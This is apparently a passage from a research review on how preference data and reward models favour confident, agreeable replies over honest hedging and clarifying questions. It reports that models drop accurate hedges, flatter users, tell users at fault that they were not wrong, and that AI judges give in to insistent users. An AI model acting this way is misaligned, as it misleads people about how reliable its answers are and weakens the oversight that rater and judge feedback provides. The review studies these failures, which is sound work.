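Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities with answers worded in different ways. They also showed 25 people hard questions of the same kind and only the opening words of an answer from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. The participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

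| Wording | Example | How often people relied on it | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic | "I'm certain it's…" | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Plain | "It's…" | 86.3% | 4.03 |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's…" | 9.5% | −1.86 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the plain and hedged scores implies that raters would choose the plain answer about 360 times as often as the hedged one. The datasets show no preference close to that strong. The reward model penalized hedges far more than the raters had, at least on very short trivia answers, which may not resemble much of its training data.

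The loss of hedges matters because, as the reliance column shows, people relied on plain statements about as much as on emphatic ones. A model that stops hedging can therefore be taken as certain even without claiming certainty. Reliance on everyday phrases was in between, at 44% for "I think it's" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's."

Three more groups of 25 then played 50 rounds in which they saw Marvin's full answers and learned the result after each decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking up the answer.

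- When Marvin hedged exactly the wrong answers, participants decided correctly 97% of the time.
- When Marvin gave five emphatic wrong answers among the first 20, participants relied on emphatic wrong answers 73% of the time. They decided correctly in 76% of the miscalibrated rounds, and in only 86% of the later rounds, when the wording was accurate again.
- When Marvin instead hedged five right answers, participants decided correctly in 66% of the miscalibrated rounds but recovered to 98%.

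Too much confidence therefore did more lasting damage than too little, at least over 50 rounds. All the participants were in the United States, their pay didn't depend on their score, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to remove careless players. The researchers also picked capitals that hardly anyone knows, so Marvin's wording was almost the only clue, whereas someone asking about a restaurant has other information to use, including their own doubts.

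### When disliking hedges is reasonable

A rater can mark down a hedge without choosing comfort over truth. If a model's hedges are poor indicators of whether its answer is right, they are clutter, and a sensible reader would prefer the answer without them.

Recent measurements give this reply some support. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that were not asked to express doubt hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The hedges scored 0.56 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

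The same data suggest another defense of the rater, which almost contradicts the first. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. When two replies conflict and only one is hedged, a rater who can't check either has a decent reason to pick the unhedged one. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, where many prompts asked models to express their confidence, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%.

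Both defenses excuse the rater but leave the training problem unsolved. A model can satisfy a rater who dislikes hedged answers by becoming more accurate or by giving the same answers without the hedges. Dropping the hedges is much easier, and the preference label rewards both equally. On the trivia questions, dropping them would have raised reliance on a doubtful answer from about 10% to about 86%.

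Accurate hedges help people reject wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI system was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns didn't change significantly. When the system placed its own hedges, 69% of them were on real errors. Acceptance of the errors it hedged fell less, from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of correct turns it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. The overall differences with the system's own hedges weren't statistically significant, so those results are only suggestive. They still fit the view that raters could learn to value hedges if models used them well. Preference training may make that harder, because it can remove hedges before they become informative.

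### How firm the choices are

All of this assumes that a rater's choice reflects a preference the rater holds. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested that assumption with a trick from psychology. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF and sometimes had to justify their choice. For four of the 20 pairs, the justification page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

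Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

The experiment suggests that people aren't strongly committed to many of their choices between unfamiliar texts, and that asking raters to explain their choices afterward is a poor check on quality. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the labels in real annotation and people in the experiment had made their choices before the swap. About a third of the justifications also described the reply the person had originally chosen, so people kept some memory of the choice. The page showed one reply at a time, which made the swap harder to catch, and AI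 models did most of the coding of the justifications.

A simpler test is to ask the same people twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same reply 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, one would expect that rate if each judgment had a 20% chance of going against the person's usual preference. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better". Many developers instead reduce every rating to a win and a loss, which treats slight and strong preferences the same.

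Unstable labels can weaken a reward model in a way that developers can easily overlook. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. In a small model, swapping about 16% of them halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected replies; halving it in a larger model took about 33%. Yet swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual measure, by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Questions whose answers raters cannot check probably produce many close calls.

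Random rating errors alone wouldn't make a model more comforting, because they shrink every difference in score toward zero. But they also weaken what the reward model learns from raters about accuracy, and it can rely on simpler patterns instead. When Wu swapped half the labels, so that there was nothing to learn from them, the reward model still tended to score longer replies higher.

AI judges don't obviously solve this problem. Wu tested fifteen of them, and nine almost always objected when falsely told that they had chosen the other reply. But when a user insisted that the other reply was much better, the typical judge gave in about 91% of the time. Users don't push back like this in ordinary labeling, so the result matters mainly where the judge can see what a user wants to hear.

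### Time and expertise

Raters don't spend long on a choice. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took an average of 57 seconds to judge how helpful a reply was, then over four and a half minutes to talk through their reasons.

Quick judgments can still be good. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports a test on legal work in which researchers deliberately varied the quality of the texts. People who compared texts recovered the intended ranking better than people who scored them with expert-written rubrics, and took a median of 1.9 minutes rather than 4.7. The advantage held across levels of annotator experience and amounts of time spent. This result supports using comparisons and is a reason not to assume that a longer form produces a better judgment. It may not extend to advice whose flaw isn't visible in the text, such as when neither reply mentions that a lease is ruinous. Experiments in which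 trained models misled evaluators who had little time give less reason to trust quick judgments.

Experts can see flaws that other people can't. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated AI answers to questions written as a patient might ask them. The laypeople rated all the models favorably and about equally. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn almost nothing about which model gave better medical answers. But the sample was tiny, the lay group was mostly young Europeans, and the two groups rated different qualities.

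Experts don't always agree, though. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently judged 50 AI replies to medical questions that left out something important. One found the handling of uncertainty appropriate in 52% of replies and the other in 70%. Their agreement was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), clinicians agreed moderately on whether replies about the urgency of a patient's case were safe, but when they judged how well the replies justified their recommendations, they had low confidence 95.9% of the time. The quality of a justification is a large part of rigor, so this low confidence makes it harder to rely on experts to label rigor.

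Experts also respond to cues. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that AI help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the physicians resisted 92% of wrong recommendations that lacked a supporting citation and only 35% of those that had one. They judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, so some may have counted one as supporting because the advice had already convinced them. A citation is also better evidence than a confident tone, but an expert who has one may stop looking for other evidence.

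### Comfort, clarity and helpfulness

Results from the comparisons closest to hard personal decisions are inconsistent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much raters prefer agreeable replies and split the results by how much was at stake. Among users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the net preference for the more agreeable reply rose from 7.8 percentage points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. Among the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. In the third dataset, whose annotators came from five countries, it stayed near zero. The first two may differ because Chatbot Arena voters were often judging answers to their own questions, as advice-seekers do, while HH-RLHF workers were only asked to imagine having written the request. However, the datasets also differ in many other ways.

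Even a consistent preference for the agreeable reply would be hard to interpret, because a comparison records which reply a rater chose but not why. Raters might prefer the reassuring answer about the restaurant because it is comforting, because it is easier to follow, or because it answers the question instead of asking several more. In the study of physicians and laypeople, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more complete and accurate were the ones laypeople found harder to understand. Comparison data would not distinguish a layperson who chose an answer for its simplicity from one who chose it for reassurance.

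Regression can't fully separate these motives, because the features occur together. Sharma and colleagues had to merge two features, matching the beliefs a user states and matching those a user implies, because the separate estimates were unreliable. Hosking and colleagues came closer by deliberately changing the tone, but their instructions also changed the length of the texts and the number of errors. A cleaner test would give raters two replies with the same facts, the same warning about the savings and the same length, but only one would say that things should work out.

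## Studies of conversation and answering before asking

Most preference data consists of judgments of single replies, but people often make hard decisions over a whole conversation. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human comparisons, compared only the assistant's last turn.

This matters for the restaurant investor, whose message leaves a lot out. A rigorous adviser would ask what they would live on, whether the $60,000 is a loan or a share, and whether the budget covers a slow first year. The adviser would also want to know early on about the investor's debts and dependents, when they will need the savings, and whether they are also guaranteeing the lease, which could cost them more than $60,000.

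When a user is deciding whether to open a restaurant, questions about the menu can wait, but the assistant needs to know what the user would live on. A reply that only asks this looks thin beside five paragraphs of confident assessment. The rater has to choose between the two replies without seeing the better advice that the question might have led to.

### Labels from simulated later turns

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this kind of labeling is why models tend to guess what users mean instead of asking. They let the conversation continue before labeling the opening reply. For short factual questions, they simulated several users, each with a different answer in mind. If the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user responded and the model then gave a final answer. The preferred opening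 reply was the one that led the most users to the answer they had in mind. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage pointless questions.

The researchers first fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to ask clarifying questions. They then trained the models further with DPO, ranking the questions either with a public reward model trained on single-turn preferences or by what happened in later turns. The scores below measure the overlap between the models' final answers and the expected ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

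| Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO with the single-turn reward model | DPO with later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead to later turns raised scores about 4 to 6 points above those from the single-turn reward model, which barely helped two of the three models. All the models in this comparison always asked a question, so the result suggests that single-turn rewards are bad at separating useful questions from useless ones. It doesn't show that raters prefer answers to questions. When the researchers let models choose between asking and answering, those trained on later turns asked questions a little over half the time and scored only 3 to 4 points higher than models that always answered directly.

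The simulated users may also have been too helpful. Asking improved scores even on questions with only one correct answer (from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2), which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that clarifying questions help in general. But the simulated users knew the answer they wanted, and their responses may have hinted at it, even though the researchers removed any that stated it outright. The restaurant investor has no such answer in mind, and neither does anyone labeling the conversation, unless they can use feedback from a real or simulated outcome.

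### How often models check what someone means

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared how often people and models check that they have understood someone. They counted three "grounding acts": asking for clarification, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what the other person said. The conversations came from emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade people to donate to charity. For each of the human expert's messages, GPT-3.5 wrote its own from the same conversation history.

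On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. Of the three settings, emotional support is probably the closest to advice on a hard decision. There, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of messages and the model in 10.8%. People asked for clarification in 3.1% of messages, and the model never did. But in the English lessons, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers.

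The study also compared models before and after preference optimization, which most work on this problem has not done. In Llama 7B models trained on human comparisons, the rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 7.0% after PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and 12.1% after DPO. The models' agreement with people about when to use these acts fell by 39.0% and 42.5%.

Shaikh and colleagues then trained a Mistral 7B model. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on agreement with people, and DPO reduced it. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, but acknowledgments rose, and requests for clarification stayed below 1%. Preference optimization therefore seemed to make models worse at checking, but the fine-tuned model already asked fewer questions than people did.

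One possible reason is that, in the preference data for the Mistral run, questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred replies and 18.4% of rejected ones. This count included every kind of question, even polite offers of more help, and AI-generated ratings decided which replies were preferred. Weaker replies may also just contain more questions.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) argue that models can recognize ambiguity but have learned that answering earns a higher reward. They tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they typically answered over 95% and asked for clarification on at most about 5%. Su and Cardie didn't test whether rewards caused the models to answer instead of asking. Many of the models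 also labeled clear questions as ambiguous, so the 60–80% figure may overstate how well they recognize ambiguity.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance drops when a user reveals a task gradually. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay needs 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before hearing about the melting will probably say three hours. The right answer is five, so the model has to abandon its own calculation once the user mentions the melting.

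Fifteen models averaged about 90% when they received the whole task at once and 65% when it came in separate pieces. They kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces arrived together in a list, so rewording the task was not the main cause of the drop. Receiving the pieces separately also made the models much less consistent, and the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled.

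On math and coding tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted a full answer in the earliest fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when they waited. Nobody assigned the models to wait, so the conversations with late attempts may have been easier in other ways. On the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer immediately, so early and late attempts could not be compared.

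A separate test gives better evidence that the earlier turns themselves lower performance. Repeating all the information in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 93.0 when it had the full task from the start. The restaurant investor may therefore get worse advice from an assistant that approves the plan before being told about the lease guarantee than from one that was told beforehand.

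Laban and colleagues didn't compare training stages, so they can't say whether preference training caused any of this. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the losses to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, and reports that a second model could reduce them by rewriting users' messages as explicit instructions. This doesn't explain why models guess at what users mean.

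Newer models still have the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models on questions that require combining several facts, and the highest-scoring model still lost an average of 5.4 points over multiple turns. But the gap seems fixable. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to match their own single-turn behavior when the same information arrived gradually, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

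### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model on what each reply leads to. For each candidate reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

reward of a reply = average of [task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement]

The task-success score compares the final result with a reference solution, and an AI judge scores engagement. The parameter λ sets the penalty for length, which is capped at 1. A question can therefore earn a high reward without solving anything if it improves the final result enough to outweigh the penalty for the added length.

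One of their examples shows how the two kinds of reward can conflict. A user wanted code to split a text file into words. One reply gave code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asked about the user's preferences first. A judge of immediate helpfulness favored the code, while the multi-turn reward strongly favored the questions.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and compared it with the original model and a version instructed to ask questions. Accuracy on math problems was 11.0% for the original, 12.5% with instructions and 16.5% after training. On coding problems, the success rates were 9.3%, 11.0% and 13.0%. Training on multi-turn rewards also beat training on immediate rewards in a document-writing task, so accounting for later turns probably contributed to the gains.

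In a test with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the multi-turn training raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

These results show that a different reward can make a model ask more and finish tasks better, but not that ordinary preference training had made the original model passive. Satisfaction is also a form of approval. The restaurant investor might enjoy and highly rate a conversation that is full of thoughtful questions but ends with unjustified encouragement. Multi-turn rewards discourage models from answering too soon, but they could still favor reassurance if nobody can check the final advice.

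### Premature closure in medical advice

Doctors define premature closure more strictly, as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing patients with several conditions, cites a 2005 study in which premature closure was the most common cognitive factor in diagnostic errors in internal medicine.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on health questions that physicians had already categorized. When a question lacked important context but looked low-risk, the models answered without seeking clarification 73–96% of the time. When context was missing but the situation might be urgent, they failed to escalate appropriately only 5–36% of the time. The models apparently responded much more reliably to signs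 of danger than to missing information. The investor's message about a skilled cook and a promising street lacks a lot of information and has few obvious signs of danger.

The 73–96% figure is probably too harsh. The basic prompt asked for a "clear, direct" response, which discourages questions. The AI judge also counted any direct answer to these low-risk questions as premature closure unless the model sought clarification. In one example, a patient described recurring hand tremors, and Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail before recommending follow-up care. The reply arguably gave advice too soon, but it did consider alternatives. Adding a safety instruction reduced premature closure by 4 to 8 percentage points across all 861 questions.

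In one case from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking could have requested tests but immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia. It missed acute leukemia, which a blood count would have pointed to.

False reassurance is harder to identify. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, the models leaned toward common diseases when they had only the patient's main complaint, and diagnosed patients better after receiving answers to a questionnaire. Guessing a common disease is sensible when little else is known, but it becomes false reassurance if the assistant treats the guess as settled and doesn't mention what could rule out something worse.

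None of these three medical studies isolates the effect of preference training, because none compares the same model before and after that training. The behavior also occurs in people. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* reports a randomized experiment in which medical students spent less time and made more mistakes on cases with a misleading finding near the beginning.

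### When a question isn't worth asking

Questions take effort to answer, and an assistant can ask too many. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 1 point for correctly identifying what the user wants, then deducts points for the length of its messages and for unhelpful questions. Models with similar success rates differed substantially in efficiency.

In the restaurant example, suppose, with invented numbers, that immediate advice has a 50% chance of fitting the investor's situation and each question subtracts 0.1 from the value of the advice. Asking what they would live on raises the chance to 80%, for a net value of 0.70. Asking next whether the money is a loan or a share raises it to 88%, but the net value drops to 0.68, so the assistant should stop after one question. A penalty of 0.01 per question seems fairer when $60,000 is at stake, and it would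 make both questions worth asking.

Telling a model to ask more questions can easily make it ask too many. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to check its understanding, it asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of emotional support messages, far more than people did, and often at different points. CollabLLM training had a similar drawback. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but directly answered only 72% of clear ones, down from 90%. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) also found that a prompted model overused clarifying questions, and that training with an explicit penalty for asking made it more selective.

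Researchers disagree on what makes a good question. The reward in *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2 points for answering early and 0.8 for a question that misses the point, and gives the most credit for asking about everything missing at once. For clinical counseling, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead penalizes asking two or more distinct questions in one turn, because this can overwhelm the person. A list of ten questions for the investor would score well under the first scheme and badly under the second.

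An assistant can often give a provisional answer along with its question instead of choosing between answering and asking, as in the rigorous reply to the investor.

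## Analyses of reward models and preference data

The effect of tone is easier to isolate in reward models than in human raters. A researcher can compare the scores of two versions of an answer that differ only in tone. If "this puts three quarters of your savings at risk" scores higher than the same sentence with "I'm not entirely sure, but" in front of it, the hedge accounts for the difference.

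### Direct and hedged answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five public reward models. Four were recent models that performed well on RewardBench 2, a leaderboard for reward models. Three of these came from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model. The questions came from a multiple-choice version of the grade-school math set GSM8K; MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; PlausibleQA, which supplies believable wrong answers; and BigBench, a mix of reasoning tasks.

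Each answer had a direct version ("The answer is…") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…"). Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model with some ability at the task should rank the four possibilities like this:

right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

Scores in this order would make honest hedging pay. Suppose the direct version scores *a* points more than the hedged one when the answer is right, and *b* points less when it is wrong. A language model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then earns more on average by hedging whenever

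p × a < (1 − p) × b

If *a* and *b* are equal, it should hedge any answer that is less than 50% likely to be right.

The actual reward models reversed the bottom of the ranking, usually scoring the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong answer in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark. The exception was the Allen Institute model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time. The top model on the leaderboard, a Skywork model built on Llama, scored the hedged version higher for only 2.4% of wrong answers on MMLU and 0.7% on the math questions. When *b* is negative, hedging never raises a language model's expected reward, even if the model is only guessing.

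Hedging also made right answers less likely to outscore wrong ones. Fein and colleagues measured accuracy as how often the right answer scored higher. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the older model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the math questions, the leaderboard's top model scored the hedged right answer higher only 26.5% of the time.

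The penalty for hedging barely depended on whether the reward model ranked the plain answers correctly. On MMLU questions, adding a hedge to the right answer lowered its score 99.7% of the time when the top model ranked the plain answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it ranked them incorrectly. This agrees with the very low scores for hedged trivia answers that Zhou and colleagues found in an older reward model.

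The test is narrow because it adds one stock phrase to one-sentence answers, and nearly all the questions have known answers. It also counts how often an answer wins, but not by how much. If direct answers won 98% of the time by a tiny margin, best-of-N selection would strongly favor them because it uses only the ranking, but light training against the same scores would change little.

### Removing a direction from the representation

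Fein and colleagues could correct the hedging penalty without retraining anything. A reward model first converts a text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and a final layer then turns the list into a score. The researchers averaged the representations of hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, *p*, is a direction in the representation that corresponds to hedging. For every new answer with representation *h*, they removed the part of *h* that lies along that direction and scored what was left:

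h′ = h − (p · h) p

About 500 questions were enough to find the direction on three of the benchmarks. The average penalty for hedging a right answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. On MMLU, the top model now favored the direct version of a right answer over the hedged one 65% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 34% of the time when it hadn't. The model apparently already had some information about its own reliability, which the blanket penalty on hedging had hidden.

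The correction worsens the top of the ranking. Even on questions they had originally ranked correctly, the corrected models scored the hedged version of a right answer above the direct version between 24% and 45% of the time. The four newer models had rarely done this before the correction.

The same method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is…"). When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored it 24% to 63% of the time, which fits the lean toward agreement that Shapira and colleagues measured on some prompts. Fein and colleagues then found a direction for agreeing with the user and removed it. On MMLU, this reduced how often the Allen Institute model favored wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, it also reduced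 how often the model favored correct suggestions, from 83% to 37%. On the math questions, the model favored wrong suggestions more often than before.

Simple linear classifiers trained on the reward models' representations separated hedged from direct answers with scores of 0.81 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Removing a single direction from the representations lowered those scores almost to chance. Classifiers trained to separate agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one scored only 0.49 to 0.77, even before any removal. A hedge is visible in the wording, but agreement is sycophantic only if the user is wrong, and these reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way. This would explain why removing one also removes the other. Penalizing all agreement during training has the same problem.

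Corrections for length bias can also overshoot. Developers of the newer reward models had curated their data to stop long answers from scoring higher. The Allen Institute model scored concise right answers to math problems above wrong ones 81% of the time, but it scored padded versions of the same answers above wrong ones only 56% of the time.

### Vagueness and flattery

A reply can be noncommittal without hedging. For example, a reply to the restaurant investor could list location, staffing, finances and marketing as the factors that success depends on, but leave out that three quarters of the investor's savings would be in one business.

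*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favor this kind of answer. A language model rewrote each reply to strengthen one feature, such as vagueness, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared the two rewrites, so any traces of rewriting would be in both. Four reward models trained on the same public data scored the pairs, and people judged 100 pairs for each feature.

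The reward models favored the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Three of the researchers served as the human judges because the questions were about language-processing research and needed expertise. They knew what the study was about, and they could recognize an empty, broad answer that a layperson might have found thorough. However, the raters who produced the training data don't seem to have liked vagueness much more than the researchers did, since it correlated about equally with both groups' choices. As with hedges, the reward models appear to have learned a stronger preference than their training data contained.

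Flattery gave a different result. The researchers wrote questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and made one version of each reply mildly more agreeable. People chose the agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it somewhat less often than people did. But three general-purpose models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose it about 75–85% of the time. Those models are now old, but developers who replace raters with AI judges should probably run this test on the judges they use.

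Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs, each containing a preferred reply and a rejected one that they had made worse, for example by making it vaguer. The models' preference for vague answers fell by about 30 percentage points, and their disagreement with people fell by about 23. For flattery, disagreement with people rose from 41% to 44%, a change within the margin of error. The models had already favored flattery less than people did, and training reduced their preference for it further.

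### What raters' choices reward

The studies above test for suspected biases. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used the data to identify biases without choosing them in advance. For each pair of replies, they took the difference between numerical summaries of the two texts and trained a small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe that difference with about four active features out of 32. Another model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

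They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding, so what remained is closer to advice than most benchmarks are. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
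| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes practical steps over advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definitive opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
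| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |

The second row supports Zhang and colleagues' suspicion about judging single replies, because the HH-RLHF raters favored direct advice over questions. The 14-point penalty for uncertainty is harder to interpret, because the feature covers both honest doubt and dodging the question, and raters have good reason to mark down dodging.

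PRISM is the clearest case of raters rewarding restraint. Its annotators started conversations about values and controversial subjects, then compared replies from 21 models. They marked down definitive opinions, but less than refusals to give an opinion. They liked concrete information (+11 for replies that dealt directly with a question about abortion) and a neutral tone (+9), which is close to what a rigorous answer to a question of contested values would offer.

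The direction of the bias depends on the dataset. Community Alignment's annotators received the same instructions as PRISM's. They favored optimism without criticism but also practical steps, while Reddit users favored encouragement over practical guidance. A developer who mixes these datasets, as many do, trains on preferences that partly contradict one another. The estimates are also correlations, so raters may have liked something else that goes along with optimism. The features recovered about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict about the choices.

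### Comfort in personal advice

The ELEPHANT benchmark measures comfort more directly. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, based it on sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. They call a reply socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, by affirming the user or avoiding anything that might feel like an imposition. This can happen even when the user states no belief and the question has no known answer.

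The researchers collected 3,027 personal questions that people had answered in earlier studies of advice, put them to eight models, and had GPT-4o label all the answers for four behaviors. They also labeled the preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets for the same behaviors.

| Behavior | Models | People | In preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
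| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% | More common in preferred replies |
| Indirect or hedged language | 87% | 20% | More common in preferred replies |
| Suggests coping or reflection instead of action that would change the situation | 53% | 17% | No significant difference |
| Accepts the user's framing | 90% | 60% | No significant difference |

The fifth behavior is moral endorsement. Cheng and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, the models said the writer wasn't in 42% of cases on average. One person had left bags of trash hanging from a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". The 2026 version of the paper, *ELEPHANT*, covers 11 models and adds a test that doesn't rely on the forum being right. Models given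 the two sides of the same moral conflict told both parties that they weren't wrong in 48% of cases.

The human answers aren't a standard of good advice. Strangers on the internet can be blunt because they never have to see the person again, and people accepted the user's framing 60% of the time, presumably because the framing was often fine. The gap in validation (76% versus 22%) may therefore reflect forum manners as much as model behavior. Still, the benchmark measures something that tests with factual questions miss. GPT-4o was among the most socially sycophantic models and Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least, whereas an earlier study of factual questions ranked the two in the opposite order.

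The last column of the table is the most relevant to training. In personal advice, raters rewarded a comforting manner, but there was no clear sign that they rewarded comforting substance, such as going along with a doubtful premise. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to favor responses that sympathize with the restaurant investor, but it is less clear whether it would also learn to favor responses that approve of the plan.

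The preference for indirect language seems to conflict with the evidence that hedged responses lose in preference comparisons. The data may explain part of this, since about two thirds of the advice requests came from PRISM, whose raters disliked definitive opinions. The two lines of research also classify the same words differently. Fein and colleagues would count "This might not be the best use of your savings" as an expression of doubt, while Cheng and colleagues would count it as a way of sparing the user's feelings. Counting hedges can't distinguish an assistant that is honestly unsure from one that has good reason to think the plan is bad but expresses doubt to soften its answer.

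### From a biased score to a trained model

None of these analyses involved training a language model on the scores being criticized. A bias found in constructed pairs will have little effect if the policy rarely writes replies with the relevant feature, or if other differences between its replies affect the score more. An earlier study, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), did include training, and its results show how much that step can matter.

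Leng and colleagues attached a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence rating to replies from a benchmark for reward models. Reward models consistently scored the same reply higher when it had a high confidence rating, even if the benchmark marked that reply as worse. A model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, did the same.

They then trained Llama 3 8B with PPO in several ways and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. These are the results, in percentage points, on three of the six benchmarks when the model answered without reasoning first:

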